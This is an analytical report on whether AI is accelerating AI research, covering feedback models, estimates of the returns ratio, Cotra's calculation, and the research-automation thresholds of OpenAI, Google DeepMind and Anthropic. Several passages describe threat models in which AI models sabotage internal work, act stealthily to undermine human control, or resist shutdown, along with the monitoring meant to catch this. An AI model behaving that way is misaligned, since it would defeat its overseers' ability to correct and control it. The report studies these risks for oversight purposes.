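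*A*^(λ − β) × *C*^λ.

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double the pace of progress, but researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is probably below 1. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

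If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of software gives the company twice the research effort, which multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71. Together, these effects make the pace about 7% faster, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If λ is 0.4 instead, the extra effort doesn't make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes about 107% as long as the last.

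| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 10 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 14 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take no more than 14 months, even when *r* is below 1 and progress is slowing. If the first doubling takes eight months, roughly the historical pace for language models, the same improvement takes about five years when *r* is 1.2 and more than nine when it is 0.8. The size of the initial speedup when AI takes over the research therefore matters at least as much for safety as whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

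Lermen's own model assumes that research ability grows in proportion to its current level, so each doubling takes the same time, as when *r* is exactly 1. If *r* stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in finite time. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because in finite natural systems friction usually slows growth long before that point and produces an S-shaped curve.

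### Estimates of *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio in a 2025 paper on whether automated research would cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. In a companion paper that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. Progress would fade quickly at the low end of that range and lead to an explosion at the high end.

Cunningham and colleagues later estimated, in September 2026, that *r* is about 1. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff and computing power. They assume that software has improved about threefold a year and that research effort has grown at about the same rate.

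This estimate is no more precise than the earlier one. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues list, training methods for small models improved only 1.5-fold a year. In another, the whole development process improved tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 0.4 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, so the data are compatible with either outcome. Cunningham and colleagues also have little information on what companies spend on each kind of research input.

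### Experiments need computing power

In the model, research is a matter of thinking, but researchers also have to test their ideas, often by training AI models. Thinking faster does not give them more chips for these experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models.

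How much this slows progress depends on whether research labour can replace compute. More labour might help a company choose its experiments better, or learn as much from smaller ones. The table below shows how much faster research would go if a company got more labour but no more compute for experiments, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

| Can labour replace compute? | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
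|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 5.5 times as fast | 50.5 times as fast | No limit |
| Partly | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | No limit |
| Hardly | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

(The rows use the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of labour and compute.)

Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas model, in which one input can partly replace another. With equal weights on labour and compute, the model halves the effect of extra AI labour. In the earlier example, the exponent on research effort falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and each doubling of software takes about 115% as long as the last instead of 93%. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2. If labour can hardly replace compute, no value of *r* keeps the acceleration going, because even unlimited labour would at most double the pace.

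Better software may also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, a fixed supply of compute would support ever more experiments, and the original condition that *r* exceed 1 would apply again. But some improvements work only in large training runs, and researchers may be unable to find or confirm them with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the company has enough training compute to use them.

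Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's authors, tried in 2025 to measure how easily labour replaces compute by using changes in the relative prices of the two. The September paper calls their results inconclusive. AI researchers also run on compute that could otherwise be used for the experiments they propose. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

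### How strong the loop is today

AI does only part of the research today, so *r* alone is not enough to tell whether the present loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply *r* by how much software improvements raise a model's capabilities and by how much capability gains raise research effort. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

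They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. By their estimate, doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points. For *r* to equal 1, those 4.5 points would also have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

They estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points gives the 9% figure, so the loop has nearly 60% of the strength it would need.

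Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that a gain in people's productivity raises total research output by less, because labour is only one input. Both corrections would weaken the loop. However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. An AI system that can run whole experiments adds more to research than one that completes lines of code, so the latest point may be worth much more than the first.

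In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut total compute to 55% of the original, and eliminating its compute use entirely would still leave 50%. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. AI is likely to be most useful where a program can check the result, for example in making models cheaper to run, and less useful in designing new architectures. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent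 to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers complain that such agents gather only the low-hanging fruit.

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, because a program can check whether an algorithm has improved. AI research would then be speeding itself up, but the effects outside mathematics and software might be modest for a while. This narrow acceleration might still be dangerous, because a program can also check whether AI has found a flaw in software, so AI might become much better at that too.

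Money could strengthen the loop, because more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This route is slower than improving software and depends on public consent and power supplies. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Cotra's calculation

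In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for this to happen. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, any increase in the rate of progress has to come from software. If each used to contribute half of the progress, doubling the total rate would require software's contribution to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, three times its old level. If software used to contribute two-thirds, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's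 part in it are both uncertain.

This step is fairly robust. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the answer is 3.3 with software progress of threefold a year and 2.6 with tenfold. The starting point is less certain, because METR measured progress mainly with an index of test scores. If AI has been speeding up progress on things that are easy to test, overall progress may not have doubled.

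Cotra estimates how much labour faster software progress would require. She assumes a Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. The labour required then grows with the square of the speed of progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. This estimate depends heavily on the weight she gives to labour.

| Weight of labour compared with compute | Labour needed for software progress 2 times as fast | Labour needed for software progress 3 times as fast |
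|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |

Companies' spending gives some indication of the right weight. Cunningham and colleagues reason that a company that spends efficiently will divide its budget according to how much each input contributes. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, which would suggest a weight of one-third. If labour can hardly replace compute, even unlimited labour could not make software progress three times as fast. An observed speed-up of that size would have to come partly from more compute for experiments or from experiments that need less compute.

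Cotra's last step accounts for the easy ideas running out. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary increase after several months may be about tenfold, though she says much more or much less is plausible. She means that every researcher would do ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way.

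The feedback model can be used to check this step. If *r* = 1 and software used to improve threefold a year, doubling the pace means a ninefold improvement each year, which requires research effort to grow ninefold as well. Staff and chips supply only the old threefold growth, so AI has to supply another threefold. If labour has a weight of one-half, that requires a further ninefold rise in labour over a year, or threefold in six months, which raises Cotra's lower figure from 4 to 12. If software progress is three times as fast, the same reasoning raises her upper figure from 9 to 81. Her estimate of 10 is near the bottom of the range from this version of the model. With a higher *r*, the required labour would grow more slowly.

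Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These reports are weak evidence, because people who use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped can easily overestimate how much time it saves on the tasks that matter. Cunningham and colleagues distrusted the earlier fourfold figure for the same reason. If the staff's true productivity gain is well below tenfold, then other causes explain more of the speed-up, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or the tests exaggerate the progress.

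### Whether the speed-up will compound

Better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra also agrees that the debate urgently needs much more and much better evidence.

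Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it falls short by a factor of only about 1.7. Both estimates put AI below the threshold, but they disagree about how far below. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

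He treats OpenAI's records of its own research tasks as important evidence. In the first seven months of 2026, the company's models reached an 80% success rate without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's standard coding tasks, a leading model reached the same rate on tasks of about three hours. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but real research is clearly harder for AI than such tests suggest. The figures are stronger evidence against an AI carrying out months of research unaided than against Cotra's calculation, which concerns people working with AI, or the loop of separate tools that Drexler described.

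In a report first published in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind identify several possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence. Each gain in capability might require a multiple of the compute needed for the last. More advanced systems might also be much more expensive to run, leaving fewer of them to do research. Developers could run out of high-quality data, though models may be able to generate their own by acting in simulations and in the real world. The researchers do not predict how severe these bottlenecks will be or when they will begin, and they conclude that continued acceleration cannot be ruled out.

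| Source | Before or after METR's November findings | Can the loop sustain itself? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Before (June) | Unknown | Nobody knows when friction will slow the growth |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Before (September) | Not yet, though it is getting stronger | Research effort rises about 9% per ECI point, and 15% is needed |
| Naam | Before (September) | No | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |
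| Cotra | After (November) | Possibly, with superintelligence within a year | Researchers may already be working about ten times as fast |

The November findings count against the earlier estimates but do not refute them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why. It defines a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects. Progress can be fast while this number is below 1, for instance just after a company adopts a much better research tool. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A doubled pace of progress therefore does not show whether a company's number is above 1.

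A pace that stays doubled for a year is stronger evidence than a brief jump, because AI's help must have kept growing as the problems got harder. But staff and computing power were growing too, and the question is what would happen without that growth. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

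Cotra's numbers do not clearly pass Cunningham and colleagues' test either. If Anthropic's researchers are 12 times as productive and labour has a weight of one-half, total research effort has risen by the square root of 12, or about 3.5 times. Over the same 16 ECI points, that is about 8% per point, still well below 15%. The internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the figure further. The result could be different for recent progress alone. If research effort had doubled over the last four points, the return would be about 17% per point, enough to sustain the acceleration if *r* is 1.

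Anthropic and OpenAI could narrow this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software improves, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they could go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

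## The AI research thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each set capability thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. Some depend on a model's skill, some on how much human work it can replace, and some on how fast AI progresses once a company uses it.

The choice affects how much warning a company gets. If a new model passes hard research tests before anyone puts it to work, the result is a leading indicator of faster research, meaning that it appears before the danger does. A year of unusually fast progress is a lagging indicator. It confirms that the danger has arrived, because by then the more capable models already exist.

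### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research and development.

OpenAI would recognise the Critical level by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

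OpenAI requires tighter security for a model that reaches the High level. If the model reaches that level in cyber capabilities, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. It has no such requirement for the High level in self-improvement, although a model that does AI research would work mostly inside the company. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring OpenAI to write a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a High model can also carry out long, harmful sequences of actions without human direction.

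At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training went ahead under stricter security, while many other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and set out the safeguards for release. A Critical finding for self-improvement might likewise delay part of the work for some weeks rather than stop it.

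OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, was simpler. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The framework grouped self-improvement with self-replication under a wider category called model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI kept self-improvement as a category with thresholds, but moved autonomous replication, including the ability to resist shutdown, to a list of topics for further research because it considered the threat models too immature. A high score on the replication tests described earlier would therefore not by itself require OpenAI to pause anything.

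OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before the update. In August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but the announcement about Astra two weeks later still linked to the 2025 version. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November, so the 2025 self-improvement levels seem to remain in force.

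### Google DeepMind

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) separates research acceleration from research automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and the second reading would require a much more capable model.

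Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft at the acceleration level and even stronger security at the automation level. It also reviews a safety case before using such a model internally on a large scale.

Google DeepMind treats loss of control separately, through two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the lower level, a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without added safeguards the company cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. The company proposes monitoring the model's written reasoning automatically. At the higher level, this monitoring would no longer be enough, and the company describes what to do then as a research problem. The 2025 version of the framework also covers misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It treats shutdown resistance as a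 possible result of a model's reasoning and stealth, and sets no separate threshold for it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has changed its threshold more often than OpenAI. Its September 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered called for stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development.

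In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. At the lower level, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, and less about somebody stealing the model.

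Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a single threshold for automated research, which the company's models can meet in two ways. One is that they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

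- Anthropic observes, or expects, progress in overall capabilities at twice the baseline rate.
- The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly.
- Automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
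- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective scaling normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at twice the rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually speed up progress much less, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The July revision settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI doubles the pace of research but a chip shortage halves it, leaving progress at its old rate. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company reasons that if the two effects continue to cancel out, progress may stay steady instead of accelerating. A company in this position could still depend on AI for most of its research.

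Anthropic no longer has the entry-level threshold. A separate threshold serves part of the same purpose. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic thinks this applies first to AI companies' own internal systems. Because the threshold depends on a system's access and how the company uses it, as well as its abilities, a company could cross it before any model could replace a junior researcher.

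Crossing the research threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all important AI development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and stronger testing of its safeguards. If its public risk report omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risks, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. Anthropic must delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if its competitors have convincing safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases it may choose to pause but has not promised to.

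### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | Type of indicator | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A worker's equivalent: a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | Leading | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical (skill) | A model's skill: a superhuman research scientist | Human researchers | Leading | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
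| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | Pace: a model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 | Lagging | The same halt |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace: substantially faster progress | Historical rates | Lagging | Stronger security; safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A worker's equivalent: a whole research team | The team's work and cost | Leading | Stronger security still; safety case |
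| Anthropic, replacement | A worker's equivalent: the entire research staff | Staff costs, within a factor of five | Leading | Monitoring, security research and risk reports; delay in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace: twice as fast | The faster of the expected and the best sustained rate without AI | Mostly lagging | The same |

A threshold described as "leading" can still give very little notice. A model that could replace a company's whole research staff might start to speed up progress within days of the company noticing. OpenAI's High level, which describes a good assistant for every researcher, gives much more warning because it falls far short of full automation. Automated research thresholds set at that level are rarer than those set close to full automation. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that OpenAI had not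 set the High level too high, since models below it are not frightening in this respect.

The companies' terminology varies, as do their thresholds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some leading developers call any feedback from AI into model improvement "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously.

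### A developer at 1.8 times its old pace

Suppose that a developer's models are improving 1.8 times as fast as in 2024, mainly because of AI, and that the 2024 pace was the developer's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much.

| Threshold | Has the developer crossed it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not on pace; only if its model is already a superhuman research scientist |
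| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably, if 1.8 times counts as substantial |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The pace alone cannot settle this |
| Anthropic, replacement | Probably not, but the pace alone cannot settle this |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Not yet, unless it expects to reach twice the old pace |

The conclusion about the High level follows from how much research labour is needed. Under the assumptions Cotra used for Anthropic, progress 1.8 times as fast requires software to improve 2.6 times as fast, which takes nearly seven times the labour. One good assistant for each researcher would provide much less. At 1.8 times the speed, a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would now take about 11. The developer would have to cut this to four weeks to reach the Critical level.

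OpenAI's policy requires the developer to tighten security but allows it to continue. Google DeepMind's probably also requires a safety case before the developer uses the model widely in its own research. Anthropic's research threshold may not require anything yet, although its separate sabotage threshold would probably apply to a company this dependent on AI.

Anthropic's result depends on how "expect" is interpreted. If the pace had risen from 1.4 to 1.8 times in six months and kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 2 in another three months. Because the policy does not specify how far ahead to look, a cautious developer could declare the threshold met today, while a less cautious one could wait. Measurement error also leaves room for judgment. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.1, the result depends on who has to prove that the threshold has or has not been met.

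A developer progressing at three times the old pace would clearly have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be well below the pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Between 2 and 5 times the old pace, a company following OpenAI's policy could continue under the High-level rules, while Anthropic would treat the same speed as the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

### How developers test for the thresholds

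Thresholds for skill and human work depend largely on tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model and sets in advance the score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, an internal group of leaders can request slower investigations, such as assessments by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

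The best-known test of research skill is RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. It gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering tasks and compares their scores after equal amounts of time. With two hours per task, the best agents in the original study scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could quickly find a decent solution but struggled to keep improving it.

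RE-Bench tasks are also easier than real research because they are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and they don't require knowledge of a large codebase. Charles Foster of METR told Transformer that the benchmark is an early warning sign because there is a big gap between it and what automating AI research would take. A failure on RE-Bench is therefore more informative than a pass, as with the easier-to-run tests in Karnofsky's scheme.

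A more general measure is the task time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose a model's horizon is four hours. A research project that takes a person a working month, or 160 hours, is 40 times as long, which is a little over five doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, the developer would have about 21 months before models reached projects of that length. The horizon is a useful leading indicator because it changes steadily long before a model can replace a human worker.

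The estimate can err in either direction. A model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable to work alone, and real research is harder than tidy test tasks, as OpenAI's internal records showed. But a company could speed up its research a great deal with agents that need a person's help every few hours. Long horizons are also expensive to measure, because testers need many long tasks and must pay skilled people to do them for comparison.

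By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous research ability, meaning that it scored so close to the top that a better model could hardly score higher. Saturated tests can no longer help show that a model is safe, though they cannot show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic relied instead on other evidence, including a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

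METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

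### The cost in warning time

Measuring the pace of progress avoids some of these problems, because researchers do not have to guess how much a skill would help in practice or how well staff can estimate their own productivity. METR had criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. A pace threshold also covers that case, which makes it a sensible addition to tests of skill.

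But a company can confirm faster progress only after it has happened. A company that releases a model every three months and wants three releases before it trusts a trend would need nine months to confirm that its pace had doubled. By then, it would have made progress that took 18 months at the old pace. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold pace for "several months". If that means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress before it could be sure. In either case, the models that the threshold should have prepared people for would already be in use.

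Some safeguards have to be started before this threshold is reached, because they take years of engineering or a change in how a company works. For the whole industry at this threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or alter a model. It also recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not get round. Anthropic can start before the threshold, and its published safety plan sets goals for such work, but it calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

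Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for early warning more explicitly, with a sixfold safety buffer so that testing would find a capability before models reached the level of concern. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer it needed. That assessment is fair, but uncertainty about the right margin is also a reason to keep a generous one. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it might make sense for earlier or more easily measured thresholds to trigger milder precautions. METR has likewise asked the company to report evidence that could give earlier warning.

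On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. It would be a leading indicator, because developers can track it during training, before a model has done any research, and it does not saturate as an exam does. But it would measure the danger only indirectly, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly as researchers if one has had much more training on long tasks. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use and how to compare models that divide it into different units.

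### Moving the line

A company that sets its own threshold can change it as its models get close to meeting it. Anthropic revised the wording or interpretation of its research threshold in April and July 2026. According to Cotra, the company stated in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. Anthropic had earlier extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six in some circumstances, and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level.

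Anthropic has given a reason for each change. It says that testing every three months had forced teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of better ones, that capabilities had not arrived in neat levels, and that the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement has been hard to define. The July revision narrowed the threshold by excluding steady or slowing progress, which is the kind of change critics worry about. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged four months later that it might soon meet the threshold.

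The change in what happens when a model crosses a threshold matters more. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal account, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments.

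OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. It may relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and disclose the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would be hard to meet for automated research, because a rival may use its best research model only internally and reveal little about it. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes to OpenAI's framework split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for voluntarily publishing an update.

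Both companies' arguments about competition have some merit, since one company's pause would not stop the others. But several companies are likely to approach automated research at about the same time, so these arguments weaken a threshold most when it is most needed.

Another complaint is that companies judge their own results. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological, cyber and other risks but none for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that OpenAI should define both "superhuman" and the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, which supports the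 point about safeguards.

Anthropic has gone further towards outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, approves the external reviewers and can request a review itself. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate.

If companies could never change the wording of their thresholds, Anthropic would still have a replication threshold from 2023 that it now considers too low, and it would have no threshold for AI research. A company could instead report its results under both the old and the new wording for a year after each change, so that outsiders could see whether the change had affected the conclusion.

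## Measuring research acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for research acceleration. In February it had rated the risk from automated research very low, and in August it had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR reviewed both assessments, and before the second review its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal company data.

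### Two risk reports

In its February report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, including AI. In May, METR accepted the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate, partly because of the flawed staff survey described in the previous section. METR relied instead on its own later tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. That absence is weak evidence about AI research, since a company that automated its own research might not announce it.

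Readers could not check much of the February report themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal tests of AI research skills and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company still rated the risk low. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found noticeably less conviction in this rating than before, because the models had saturated the company's best tests.

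Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

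No available method can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2. Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was well below the threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

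That external review came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report it assessed. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training in 2026: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic therefore finished training two more models between the risk report's cut-off date and the review's publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested its own external review, but had not done so when Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

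### METR's estimate of the pace

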